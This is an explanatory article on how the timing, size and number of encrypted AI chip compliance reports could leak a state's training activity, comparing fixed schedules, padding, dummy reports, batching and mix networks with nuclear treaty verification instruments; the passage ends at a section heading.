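# Hiding the timing and size of AI chip compliance reports: fixed schedules, padding, dummy reports and batching

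## What the timing and size of chip reports can reveal

An AI chip compliance report is a signed message from a chip, or from a device beside it, about whether the chip's use stayed within agreed limits. States could require such reports in a future agreement on AI, for instance one that caps the size of training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. Encryption would keep outsiders from reading the reports, but they could still see when a data centre sent them, how long each one was and how many it sent. Outsiders could then use traffic analysis, which draws conclusions from the timing, size, number and route of messages, to work out when a country trains its models and roughly how much hardware it uses to train them.

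The Prover is the state or company whose chips are being monitored. It wants to demonstrate compliance while keeping its workloads secret. It sends its reports to the Verifier, a foreign state or international body that judges compliance. An outside observer, such as another government's intelligence service or a company that runs the cables, sees the encrypted reports pass but cannot read them.

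### Why an agreement might rely on reports

A state that limits its own AI development may put itself at a disadvantage if its rivals secretly continue, so neither side has much reason to sign an agreement without a way to check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this checking into confirming that the declared uses of large numbers of chips follow the rules and confirming that nobody is using chips without declaring it. The paper describes six largely independent ways to gather evidence. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. The other three are technical. Security features inside the chip could log its activity for confidential analysis. Taps on the network between chips could compare intercepted data with the declared work. Sensors such as power meters could show whether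 the declared work accounts for the computing the site must have done. Any of these technical methods could produce a regular message to a Verifier.

The parties can negotiate what a report contains, and some contents reveal far more than others. The most natural item to include is the amount of compute used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done, lets the Verifier check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. (A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.) Checking the registry may require considerable detail, but the last step needs only a total for the period, not the hour each job began.

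A report might also classify the workload, for example as training or inference (running a finished model to answer users). Scher and Thiergart expect classification from outward measures such as power consumption to be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive. A secure processor beside the chip that could compare the chip's memory with a declared workload would have more evidence. A report might also include the chip's location. A chip can show roughly where it is by timing its exchanges with servers at known places, provided that nobody has extracted its private signing key. A smuggler who had the key could make a chip in one country appear to answer from another. Device health (temperature, errors and firmware state) matters mostly to the chip's owner, although a Verifier would want to know about altered firmware before believing anything else in the report.

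Chip reports reveal least when the chip, or the device beside it, does all the checking locally and sends only a verdict of pass or fail. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as the protection of sensitive information, especially models, data and code, from unauthorised access, and sending only a verdict protects such information well. But a training run's start date, length and number of chips may also be state or commercial secrets, and verdicts sent at the wrong times reveal all three.

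### Chip reporting in late 2026

No treaty requires chip reports, and the hardware that rival states would need before trusting them is still mostly at the design stage. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed would take years of research, though inspectors with physical access to data centres could often replace the missing technology. But they thought engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Baker and colleagues still expected that states could probably circumvent the on-chip and off-chip methods until the research made substantial progress.

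The closest existing parallels to chip reports come from American export control, which is concerned more with where a chip is than with what it computes. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require advanced chips sold abroad to carry, or come with, a mechanism for detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the legislative record in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The mechanism could be facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative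 Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls that representatives of NVIDIA, the association's most prominent member, agreed in private technical discussions that the company could track its chips. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

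*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill, which requires a report to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations. Because this report is sent only when something may have gone wrong, anyone who recognises it in network traffic can infer what it says, even if it is encrypted. The leak may be harmless in export control, but between rival states it could start a crisis before the Verifier had examined the evidence.

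NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence already sends machine reports at scale. Its software agent, which a data-centre operator installs on each machine, streams readings on power, temperature, utilisation and errors to a cloud service. It also runs an integrity check, daily or on demand. According to NVIDIA, the GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual kind of AI chip) measures its own configuration and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the device. A remote service then compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA at first presented the tool as optional and stressed that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States, and said the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification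 for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company gave no start date. It also cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

NVIDIA's *Configuration* page specifies that, by default, each machine exports health data every minute, its inventory every hour and an integrity attestation every day. Someone watching the cable would therefore see much the same timing from a busy machine as from an idle one. They could still estimate the number of machines, since 125 health exports a minute point to 125 machines. Message length may reveal more, because each export includes the events of the past minute and none of the listed settings fixes its size. An eventful minute would probably produce a longer message.

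Whoever receives the data doesn't need to infer activity from the timing and size of reports. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes a dashboard that shows each machine's utilisation and power in near real time, and the service keeps the data for 365 days by default. That suits an owner who wants to monitor a fleet, but a Prover would object to a foreign Verifier having the same view. The Verifier would also object, because the operator can lengthen the intervals or switch the attestation off.

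### One thousand chips, seen from the cable

Under event-driven reporting, a chip sends a report when something happens. Suppose that a data centre with 1,000 chips works this way, and that each chip sends one encrypted report when it starts a job and another when it finishes. The site is small (Baker and colleagues have in mind thousands of chips running for months), and all the figures are invented. An onlooker on the outgoing cable notes only times and counts. After 30 days the log looks like this:

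| When | Reports seen | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | 800 within seconds | A large job starts on 800 chips |
| Days 1 to 22, mostly 08:00 to 23:00 | 300 groups of eight each day | About 150 short jobs a day on eight-chip machines, probably started by staff |
| Day 9, 02:10 | 800 within seconds | The large job stops |
| Day 9, 02:50 | 800 within seconds | The large job resumes, perhaps after a fault |
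| Day 22, 09:00 | 800 within seconds | The large job ends |
| Day 23, 09:00 | 1,000 within seconds | A new job starts on every chip |
| Rest of days 23 to 30 | None | The new job is still running |

The large job ran on 800 chips for 21 days, less a 40-minute stop, which makes about 402,700 chip-hours. An onlooker who knows the chip model and assumes 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second for each chip can estimate that the job took roughly 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and compare that with a treaty's cap on training. The burst on day 23 reveals the size of the whole fleet, and the silence after it suggests that the Prover has committed all of it to one project. The onlooker could infer all this even if each of the 57,000 reports the site sent that month contained only the word "pass".

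Times and counts leave some ambiguity because a start and an end look alike from outside. The same log would fit 800 chips that finished a job on day 1, stood idle until day 9, worked for 40 minutes and then stood idle until day 22. Few operators would leave that much expensive hardware unused, so the onlooker would probably guess right. Message size can remove the ambiguity. If a start report takes 600 bytes and an end report takes 1,400, because the end report adds totals for the job, the onlooker can tell from length alone whether each burst marks a start or an end.

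### Hiding from outsiders and hiding from the Verifier

An outside observer could be watching the cable, but the Verifier receives the same messages at the same times and can also read their contents. A measure that works against an outside observer may therefore do nothing against the Verifier.

Suppose the data centre sends exactly one message per chip every hour, all of the same length. It puts start and end reports into these hourly slots as they arise and fills the empty slots with dummy reports, which look like real ones but have no real content. Over 30 days the site sends 720,000 messages, and an outside observer's log shows the same 1,000 every hour. The Verifier decrypts the messages and discards the 663,000 dummies. It then has the 57,000 real reports, most of them sent within an hour or so of the event, and can recover nearly everything in the table.

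In constant-rate reporting, each chip sends one report of fixed size in every time slot, whether it is busy or idle. If each chip sends a genuine verdict every hour, the outside observer still sees 1,000 messages an hour and cannot tell that anything has changed. The Verifier, however, now holds 720,000 real verdicts, has nothing to discard, and cannot work out from their arrival times when any job began. This protection fails if the contents of the reports reveal the same information. For example, if each hourly report also lists the compute used in that hour, the Verifier can reconstruct the table from the contents, and the schedule protects the Prover only from outsiders.

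No sensible Verifier would accept a scheme that let the Prover make dummy reports the Verifier could not tell from reports by real chips. Such dummies would need valid signatures, and a Prover that could produce them at will could also use them to cover for a chip that it had moved abroad or put to forbidden use. Hiding information from the Verifier therefore requires either genuine reports that contain less or a device that both sides trust to apply agreed rules. Fleet size is a partial exception. Dummies in the name of non-existent chips can mislead outsiders about it, and the Verifier would normally know the true number already, since an agreement on chips has to begin by counting them.

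### Four tools and their costs

On a **fixed schedule**, reports are sent at set times, separated by a reporting interval T. The main drawback is delay. If a violation begins just after a report is sent, the next report comes almost a full T later. The average wait is half of T, or 30 minutes on an hourly schedule. This wait is part of the detection delay, the time from the start of a violation until the Verifier has usable evidence of it.

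A fixed schedule also helps the Verifier detect withheld reports. Under event-driven reporting, a Prover that runs a forbidden job can send nothing, and the chip will look idle. With a schedule, the Verifier would notice the missing report at the next slot, and an agreement could treat it as a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that the rules could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. But a predictable schedule can also help a cheater. Rehman objects to the "periodic" inspections in the Chip Security Act, arguing that a cheater who knows the date can clear the site beforehand. The same objection applies to any chip report that captures only the moment of sending, so a scheduled report has to cover the whole interval since the last one.

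**Uniform size.** Padding adds filler to bring every message to the same length, which increases traffic. If the data centre pads its 600-byte and 1,400-byte reports to 1,500 bytes each, the volume rises by about half. This increase is the overhead, the extra traffic sent for concealment as a share of the real traffic. The designers must choose a length that fits the longest report they can foresee, because an unusually long message about a fault would otherwise stand out when the Prover least wants attention. The Verifier removes the filler, so padding hides nothing from it.

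Dummy reports add traffic and some complexity. Filling every hourly slot in the example takes 11.6 dummies for each real report, but the total traffic is still small, at about 1.1 gigabytes a month for the entire site (720,000 messages of 1,500 bytes). The engineering is harder than providing the bandwidth. Dummies must match real reports in length, encryption and route, and they must keep flowing when a chip crashes or loses power, or gaps in the traffic will reveal the failure.

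**Batched release.** Batching means holding finished reports for a time H and sending many together. If the example's data centre released its start and end reports only once every seven days, the bursts would disappear and an outside observer would see four totals of 17,600, 18,400, 16,800 and 4,200. The observer could no longer tell the hour of each job, but could still tell from the fall in the fourth week that the site had changed its work, so batching also needs dummy reports to even out the totals. A timestamp inside each report would still give the Verifier the exact times. Delay is again the main drawback, because evidence of a violation could wait in the queue for up to a week. That favours a breakout, which is a rapid move past a treaty limit meant to succeed before others can respond.

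## Nuclear treaty instruments that report on a fixed clock

Arms-control engineers have long had to design instruments that operate near one state's secrets and report to another state. Three of their designs are relevant to the timing of chip reports: a plutonium detector that American laboratories specified in 2001 for a storage facility in Russia, the sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests, and a Cold War scheme for counting missiles without locating them. Only the sensor network is known to have entered service.

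### A plutonium detector with twelve lights

In the 1990s the United States helped build a storage facility at Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex, for plutonium and other material from dismantled weapons. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), an audit for the US Congress, the purpose was to help Russia eliminate nuclear weapons. American inspectors wanted evidence that the containers held weapons plutonium, but any useful radiation measurement could expose classified information. Russia was therefore in the Prover's position and the United States in the Verifier's.

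The engineers' answer was an information barrier, which Duncan MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* describes as a combination of hardware, software and procedures that keeps classified data inside and lets only unclassified results out. Each result, called an "attribute", is a yes or no on whether a measured value meets an agreed threshold. MacArthur adds that the best way to protect data is never to collect it. Likewise, a chip that doesn't record when its jobs start has no stored start times to leak.

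*Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues, 2001) sets out the requirements for the Mayak instrument. One detector counts neutrons, another records gamma rays, and a computer behind the barrier uses their data to check four attributes: whether plutonium is present, whether its mix of isotopes is typical of weapons, whether it is in metallic form, and whether its mass passes a threshold. When a classified item is inside, the inspectors see only red and green lights. The recommended display has twelve lights: eight for the four attributes, two to show whether the system is secure or open, a green one for a completed measurement, and a red one for a malfunction.

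The computer sends the "complete" signal only after the measurement has run for a fixed period. The specification ties the measurement time to accuracy and throughput. The expected items had to pass the thresholds with high statistical confidence in the agreed time, and a normal measurement could take no more than an hour. A fixed period would also help keep the contents secret, though this is an inference from the design. If a detector instead stopped as soon as it had 10,000 counts, enough for a precision of about 1%, it would take 100 seconds to measure an item that produced 100 counts a second and 200 seconds to measure one that produced 50. An inspector with a watch could then compare the contents of two containers even if their lights were identical.

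A device that checked a chip's workload and sent its verdict as soon as it finished would have the same weakness, since a longer log usually takes longer to check. Holding every verdict until a set time hides how long the check took, provided the slowest check finishes before then.

MacArthur and colleagues do give a security reason for a different timing rule. In the recommended hardware, a latch updates the lights only once per measurement cycle. This prevents faulty or malicious software inside the barrier from sending out classified data as a rapid flicker. If each pair of attribute lights can show only red or green, the four pairs carry at most four bits per measurement.

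Errors are handled similarly. The red light comes on only after the measurement has ended, and the system then shows neither the type of fault nor any attribute results. The type of fault can reveal something about the item. For example, software in an earlier American prototype checked the gamma detector's dead time, the periods when it is still processing one ray and cannot register the next. An error message that named dead time would hint at a strong source. Under the Mayak rules, staff could find the cause after they had removed the classified item and opened the system. The Russian operator could also have private access to more detail, if that weakened neither the secrecy of the data nor the Americans' ability to trust the result. Chip reports could follow the same division, with the Verifier receiving only "no result" and the chip's owner receiving the fault code, since an overheating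 warning, for example, suggests that a chip is under heavy load.

A separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power if a door opens, a tamper sensor trips, the electrical ground fails or someone loads classified material incorrectly. Losing power erases the computers' measurement data and turns off the display. Inspectors can see when a shutdown happened, but nothing on the outside shows what caused it.

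This silence protects the Prover, but it leaves the Verifier unable to tell a loose wire from an attempted break-in. The operator could also use the manual power cutoff switch to abandon a measurement that was going badly. The specification requires written procedures for measuring an item again after an error. A chip agreement would need similar rules, such as a limit on unexplained failures and an inspection of any site that exceeds it.

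It is unclear whether anyone built the Mayak instrument, and there appears to be no public account of its construction or use. According to NTI's *Mayak Production Association*, the store began accepting material in July 2006, after the two governments had resolved their disagreements over transparency, access and liability. Observers at the time were less sure that the governments had settled the transparency terms.

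Russia did build a closely related system, the AVNG, which came out of the Trilateral Initiative, a joint effort by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (Smith and MacArthur 2019, *AVNG*). The United States paid for it, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear research institute in Sarov, built it. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes three days of trials there in June 2009. The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, followed events by telephone and each afternoon watched video of that morning's work. Each day they handed over an object that the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the video to confirm that the recording was new.

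The staff then provoked several failures by opening the electronics-room door in secure mode, opening the neutron counter during a run, pressing the emergency stop and switching off the circuit breaker. The computers shut the system down in a controlled way and powered it off, as designed. The AVNG's panel also had lights showing the current stage of the measurement. Such lights are harmless if every stage has a fixed length, but if a stage lasts until the detector has enough data, they let an observer time each stage instead of only the whole measurement.

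### How much a single verdict can leak

A pass or fail result can reveal secret information even when its timing does not. *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, by Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, simulates an item that contains caesium and a second isotope, either cobalt or yttrium. The host wants to prove that the item is genuine without revealing which second isotope it contains. The barrier shows "valid" if the radiation count falls inside a permitted range and "invalid" if it does not.

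The identity of the second isotope is at most one bit of information. With one fairly wide range, the valid-or-invalid signal could reveal nearly 0.8 of that bit. How much it reveals depends on what the monitor already believes. In the simulation, a genuine cobalt item gives about 1,510 counts a second, and one of the fakes, which contains yttrium, gives about 1,700. A monitor who had somehow narrowed the possibilities to these two would learn the isotope from a "valid" result.

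The host cannot know the monitor's beliefs, so Reinhardt and colleagues propose judging a barrier by the worst case:

I\*(X; Y) = max<sub>f</sub> Σ<sub>y</sub> p(y) · D<sub>KL</sub>( p(X | y) ‖ f )

X is the protected fact, Y is what the monitor sees, and f is the monitor's prior beliefs about X. D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far an observation y moves those beliefs. The sum gives the average shift, and the maximum picks the prior beliefs that make it largest. Very little information leaked in the simulation when the range was narrow, but a narrow range also rejects more genuine items.

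A chip verdict could leak information in the same way. If a Verifier knows from other intelligence that a site is running one of two projects, and only one of them would break the cap, a pass identifies the project. The measure extends to several observed quantities at once, so designers could use it to assess what a report's arrival time and verdict reveal together. They could then state a leakage budget, an agreed upper limit on what the timing and volume of reports may reveal.

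### Continuous and on-request stations in the test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a worldwide monitoring network whose sensors send raw recordings to a data centre in Vienna. The network is designed to include 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012, in *CTBTO*), which measure the same thing but report in different ways.

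A primary station sends its data continuously, in frames that each cover less than 10 seconds of rapid ground motion or less than 30 seconds of slow ground motion. The frames should reach Vienna within five minutes. The centre there must receive at least 98% of the expected data, and 97% on time. The 2% allowed to go missing equals about 29 minutes a day, or just over seven days a year. The station or its national data centre also stores more than seven days of recordings, which can fill gaps after a communications failure.

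A station sends frames at the same rate whether the ground is still or a bomb has just exploded nearby, so an outside observer can't learn about events from their timing. The observer might learn about events from the frames' size, as with NVIDIA's health exports, because the requirements do not fix a frame's length in bytes, and a station that compressed its data could produce longer frames during an earthquake.

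After an outage, a station sends its newest data first to restore the live stream, then works backwards through the backlog. Frames in the newer format have sequence numbers, and the station and the centre exchange records of which frames have arrived, so the centre can identify gaps. The station signs each channel, and can also sign the whole frame, using a private key in tamper-resistant hardware. These signatures allow the centre to detect altered data.

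Numbered chip reports would allow the same repairs, but a burst of old reports would show an outside observer that the site had been cut off and for roughly how long. Every scheduled report could instead reserve space for an older verdict, so that a chip could clear its backlog without sending extra messages. Verdicts are tiny, so the reports would hardly grow.

The stations also report whether the clock is synchronised, whether a calibration signal is running and whether the equipment vault's lid or door is open. This state-of-health data helps the centre decide how far to trust a recording. At Mayak, the Verifier would have had only a single light for unspecified errors. The difference makes sense because an open vault reveals nothing about the ground motion, while a detector fault may reveal something about a warhead component. Chip designers could sort health signals by how much they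 reveal about the workload. A wrong clock or a broken seal would reveal little, and the Verifier has good reason to ask about both, whereas temperature and memory use follow the workload much more closely.

An auxiliary station sends data only when the centre asks for it. Once primary stations have detected an event, the centre makes a preliminary estimate of its location. It then requests data from every auxiliary station within 30 degrees (about 3,300 kilometres) of that location and from others likely to have recorded the event. Each request specifies the station, the channels and the start and end times, and the station usually replies by email. This is event-driven reporting, although the Verifier's request prompts the message. An outside observer who saw which stations replied could infer that the centre had detected something, and roughly where. A station's host can learn more, because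 the request gives the exact period of interest.

This hardly matters for a seismic network, because earthquakes prompt requests as well as explosions do, so a request does not imply an accusation. In a chip agreement, a Verifier that asked for extra reports only when it was suspicious would show the Prover which chips and dates had drawn its attention. A cheating Prover could then stop the job or prepare an explanation. The Verifier could hide its suspicions by constantly sending requests to randomly chosen chips, though this would mean more work for both sides.

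CTBTO's later *International Data Centre* confirms that auxiliary stations still send data only on request. The network now connects more than 300 facilities and carries over 30 gigabytes a day, including what the centre sends on to member states. Its current communications system began operating in 2018, has target availabilities of 99.5% to 99.95% for individual links, and must deliver data within seconds. Staff in Vienna monitor for missing data and investigate every failure. Causes have included rodent-damaged cables, power cuts and technical malfunctions.

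Reaching a conclusion can take much longer than delivering the data. The centre issues its first automatic list of events after one hour, a second after four hours and a third after six, and the analysts' reviewed bulletin follows within two days. Radioactive particles, which can show that an explosion was nuclear, may take days or weeks to drift to a sensor. Detection delay for chips will likewise include the time the Verifier needs to turn reports into usable evidence. If analysts take two days to review an anomaly, cutting the reporting interval from an hour to a minute reduces the total delay very little.

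The comparison with chips has an important limit, because seismic data are not the host's secret. Every state that has signed the treaty has a right to all the monitoring data, so the recordings must be provably authentic but need not be hidden from the Verifier. Coyne and colleagues trace the demand for speed partly to the deadlines for on-site inspections, and they do not give hiding activity as a reason for sending data continuously. The network is good evidence that many states can keep hundreds of instruments reporting on strict terms for years, but it is no evidence that a fixed schedule can protect a secret from the party that receives the data.

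Missing data are also less serious in a seismic network, because several stations usually record the same large event and can partly make up for one that fails. No other chip records the work covered by a missing chip report, so a 2% allowance is far riskier for chip reports.

### Counting missiles at 1,000 sites

The third design tried to reveal the number of missiles while hiding their locations. ScienceBlogs describes it based on a 1996 chapter by Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at the American company Sandia. In Simmons's account, the SALT II arms agreement of 1979 would have limited the United States to 100 Minuteman missiles spread over 1,000 launch sites. Trucks would shuttle between the sites, some with a missile and some with a dummy load, so that the Soviet Union could never know which 100 sites to attack.

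The details are doubtful. One reader of the blog objected that SALT II required no such reduction in Minuteman missiles, and Simmons may have confused them with the MX, another American missile. Simmons was also writing roughly 20 years after the events, partly from notes that no longer made sense to their author.

The Soviet Union still needed to check the total. Each site would have a sealed unit with sensors that could detect a missile, a transmitter and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. The Soviet side would query all the units and supply a value for each. The module would answer "missile" or "no missile", with a checksum. Only the Americans would know which serial number belonged to which site. More than 100 "missile" answers would prove a violation.

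Under the plan, every site answers in every round, so neither the query nor the existence of an answer singles a site out, as it can with on-request stations. But the count is reliable only if no missile moves between sites during the round. A missile would be counted twice if it moved from a site that had already answered to one that had not, and missed if it moved the other way. Chip reports have the same problem when a job moves between machines. If all the reports cover the same interval, the Verifier can add up the work without double counting.

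Simmons found a flaw in the plan after other experts had approved it. If the Soviet Union could choose how its module computed the checksum, it could hide information in the answers that revealed where the missiles were. Ten bits are enough to identify one site among 1,000. Cryptographers call this a subliminal channel. It can arise whenever a device has several valid ways to send the same answer, because the choice among them can carry a second message. The US National Security Agency, which had helped to develop the plan, accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it easy to prevent. The United States never used the plan, which Simmons attributed to its cost rather than the flaw.

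A Prover would have the same worry about a reporting device the Verifier designed. The device might hide information in its choice among several valid signatures, or in the filler that pads its reports. Designers can remove these choices by using a signature method that allows only one valid signature per message and filler that both sides can predict.

A device can also hide information in when it sends its reports. By sending each hourly report slightly early or slightly late, it could pass one hidden bit an hour, or 720 bits in 30 days. A thousand chips could pass 90 kilobytes, more than enough for a list of job start times. A schedule prevents this only if something other than the suspect device enforces it precisely. The recommended Mayak hardware partly does this, because its latch limits how often the lights can change. But the computer behind the barrier triggers the latch, so the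 exact moment of release still depends on software. For chip reports, a separate clock that both sides had inspected could release each message at the end of its slot, regardless of when the device finished it.

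## Mix networks: releasing messages in batches

A separate release clock hides when a device finished its report. But if reports leave in the order they arrived, anyone who can watch them arrive and leave can still match each report to its chip. Designers of anonymous email, who have worked on this problem since 1981, solve it by collecting messages, shuffling them and releasing them together.

### Chaum's mix

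Chaum (1981), in *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms*, wanted to hide who writes to whom, and when, from an opponent who can see every message on a network and can also add, remove or alter messages. The proposal puts a computer called a mix between the senders and the recipients. A sender encrypts message M with the recipient's public key K<sub>a</sub>, adds the recipient's address A, and encrypts the result again with the mix's public key K<sub>1</sub>. The mix removes the outer layer:

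K<sub>1</sub>( R<sub>1</sub>, K<sub>a</sub>( R<sub>0</sub>, M ), A ) → K<sub>a</sub>( R<sub>0</sub>, M ), A

R<sub>0</sub> and R<sub>1</sub> are long random strings. Without them, anyone could encrypt a guess with the public key and see whether the result matched. This would easily reveal a verdict, because there are only two guesses to try.

The mix waits until it has a batch of equal-sized items. It decrypts each one, discards R<sub>1</sub>, sorts the results alphabetically and sends them out together. Decryption changes each item's appearance and sorting removes the order of arrival, so an onlooker cannot tell which output came from which input. The mix also discards duplicates, because otherwise an attacker could copy a message, submit it twice and look for the output that appeared twice.

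Several mixes can work in series, each removing one layer of encryption. A single honest mix is then enough to keep the link between sender and message secret. One honest mix is also enough in modern mix networks, according to *Quantifying Mix Network Privacy Erosion with Generative Models* (2025), which gives Nym and HOPR as recent examples in use.

Compliance reports all go to the Verifier, but a mix could hide which chip sent each one. The Prover could run the mix inside its own data centre, so it would not have to trust anyone else to keep this secret. The Verifier would need proof that the mix had not dropped a failing report or replaced it with a passing one. Chaum's mix gives senders signed receipts and signs each output batch, so a sender can prove that its message is missing. *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (Cheu, Smith and colleagues, 2018) describes a stronger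 method, the verifiable shuffle, in which the mix also produces a cryptographic proof that it output the same set of messages it received.

In a system for chips that combined these pieces, each chip would sign the outside of its sealed report, and the Verifier would check that every registered chip had submitted one. The mix would then remove the outer layer, shuffle the reports and prove that it had done so correctly, and the Verifier would open a set of verdicts with no names on them. The random strings are a weak point, because a chip could generate a string that secretly identifies it, much as Simmons's missile module could have hidden a location in its checksum. Both sides would therefore have to agree on how chips generate the strings.

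### When a mix should release its messages

Chaum allowed mixes to run continuously or periodically. *From a Trickle to a Flood* (Serjantov, Dingledine and Syverson, 2002) compared the release rules that designers had proposed since then. In the table, r is the number of messages arriving per second, and a round is the time from one release to the next.

| Type of mix | When it releases | Average wait | Longest wait | Smallest batch |
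|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | When n messages have arrived | (n − 1)/2r | No limit | n |
| Timed | Every t seconds | t/2 | t | Empty |
| Threshold or timed | At whichever comes first | Depends on traffic | t | Empty |
| Threshold and timed | Every t seconds, if at least n are waiting | Depends on traffic | No limit | n |
| Threshold pool | When n new messages have arrived, but f stay behind | About 1 + f/n rounds | No limit | n |

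A threshold mix suits a spy in a hostile country, who would rather have a message arrive late than have it traced. A timed mix suits people who need prompt delivery, but someone who writes at a quiet hour may be alone in the batch. Serjantov and colleagues point out that the two behave identically if messages arrive at a constant rate. Chips that report at a constant rate meet this condition. If 1,000 chips each report once an hour, an hourly mix always has 1,000 reports to shuffle, and no report waits more than an hour. Chaum had already suggested that every participant send the same number of messages to each batch, using dummies where necessary.

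A pool mix holds some messages back at random, so a message may leave with others that arrived much later. Mixmaster, an anonymous email service, used a version of this method for years. At fixed intervals, it sent a set fraction of the messages it held beyond a minimum number.

### Late reports from a pool

Suppose that 1,000 reports reach a pool mix each hour and that 500 stay behind at every release. The mix then holds 1,500 reports just before it releases, and sends 1,000 of them, chosen at random. Each report has a chance of f/(n + f) = 500/1,500, or 1/3, of staying. The chance that it is still there after k releases is (1/3)<sup>k</sup>, and the average extra wait is

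1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2 a round,

or 30 minutes. This equals f/n. (The formula that Serjantov and colleagues print would give a third of a round, but it conflicts with their own worked example, which agrees with f/n.)

Of the 1,000 reports that arrive in a given hour, about 667 leave at the first release, 222 at the second and 74 at the third. The other 37, or 3.7%, are still in the mix after the third release. Over a 30-day month of 720,000 reports, nearly 1,000 would miss at least six releases, and the most delayed report would probably miss about 12.

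These late reports would seldom hide a continuing violation. If 800 chips start a forbidden job and all send failing reports, about 533 of those reports leave at the first release. If a single chip fails every hour, the chance that none of its failing reports leaves the mix in three releases is only about 1 in 729. A brief violation on one chip is more likely to be detected late, since it may produce only one failing report.

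A bigger problem is that the pool delays the detection of missing reports. With an hourly timed mix, the Verifier can raise the alarm as soon as a release contains 999 reports instead of 1,000. With the pool, the absent report may still be waiting for release. To keep false alarms below one a month at this site, the Verifier would have to wait for 13 releases before treating a report as missing. A Prover that switched off a chip's reporting would gain half a day before the alarm. The designers could force out every report by its third release, which would affect about 37 reports an hour, but an observer would then know that each report was at most three rounds old.

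The Verifier needs to know which hour each report covers to tell when a report is missing. But it can then use the hours to sort the reports back into their original groups of 1,000, so the pool hides no more from the Verifier than a timed mix would. The pool's remaining advantage is that it makes the mix harder to attack.

### Flooding and blocking

An attacker can defeat a threshold mix by supplying nearly the whole batch. The attacker delays the target message until the mix is empty, then lets it in with n − 1 messages of its own. When the batch comes out, the attacker recognises its own messages, and the remaining one is the target. Against a timed mix, the attacker can isolate the target without sending any messages, by blocking everyone else's for one interval.

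A pool slows both attacks because the attacker first has to clear out the genuine messages already in it. Serjantov and colleagues give the example of a mix that takes in 100 messages a round and keeps 60. After five rounds, in which the attacker sends 500 messages, less than one genuine message remains on average. After nine rounds, there is a 99% chance that none remain. O'Connor's *On Blending Attacks For Mixes with Memory* derives the exact probabilities. For a mix that takes in 160 messages a round and keeps 100, the chance that clearing the pool takes more than 20 rounds is below one in a million.

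O'Connor suggests choosing a pool large enough that the operator will notice the attack before it succeeds. If the mix accepts at most 500 messages a round and the operator can detect blocked traffic within three rounds, a pool of 250 gives the attacker less than one chance in 10,000 of clearing it in time. The ratio of new messages to pooled messages is two to one, as in the chip example, so a message has the same 3.7% chance of still being in the pool after three releases. Messages that stay in the pool that long stop the attacker from clearing it, but they would also reach a Verifier late.

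A closed list of registered chips prevents ordinary flooding. Serjantov and colleagues assume that an attacker can send from many addresses, because checking senders' identities is difficult on an open network and would undermine the senders' anonymity. Neither problem applies to chips, because the Verifier already knows which chips exist. The mix can accept one signed report from each chip per interval and reject everything else. *DAP* (Geoghegan, 2026), a draft internet standard for collecting totals from many devices, likewise recommends identities programmed into the hardware, probably combined with a limit on how often each device may report.

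The list does not help against someone who already knows what most of the reports say. Geoghegan warns that whoever receives a total can subtract the known values, which shrinks the group in which the rest are hidden. A Verifier that had the signing keys of 999 chips, or had learned from other intelligence what those chips reported, could isolate the thousandth chip's report.

Blocking also remains possible, but a closed list makes it easy to notice. The mix should receive 1,000 reports and can hold back any smaller batch, but one dead chip would then delay the whole site's reports. Mathewson and Dingledine (2005), in *Practical Traffic Analysis*, mention the same flaw in PipeNet, an early design with constant padding on every link, where a single user could shut down the network by not sending. Setting the minimum at, say, 950 reports would allow for ordinary breakdowns. A mix can also detect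 blocking by sending messages to itself and checking that they return, as in *The Loopix Anonymity System* (2017).

The mix itself may be dishonest. Serjantov and colleagues observe that the freedom to hold messages back, which protects an honest mix, also lets a dishonest one delay a message until the timing suits an attack. Many methods of checking a mix also depend on messages leaving predictably. This is a strong argument against using a pool for chip reports. If every report is due at the next release, a Prover cannot explain a missing failure report by claiming that it is still being held.

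### Comparing many batches over time

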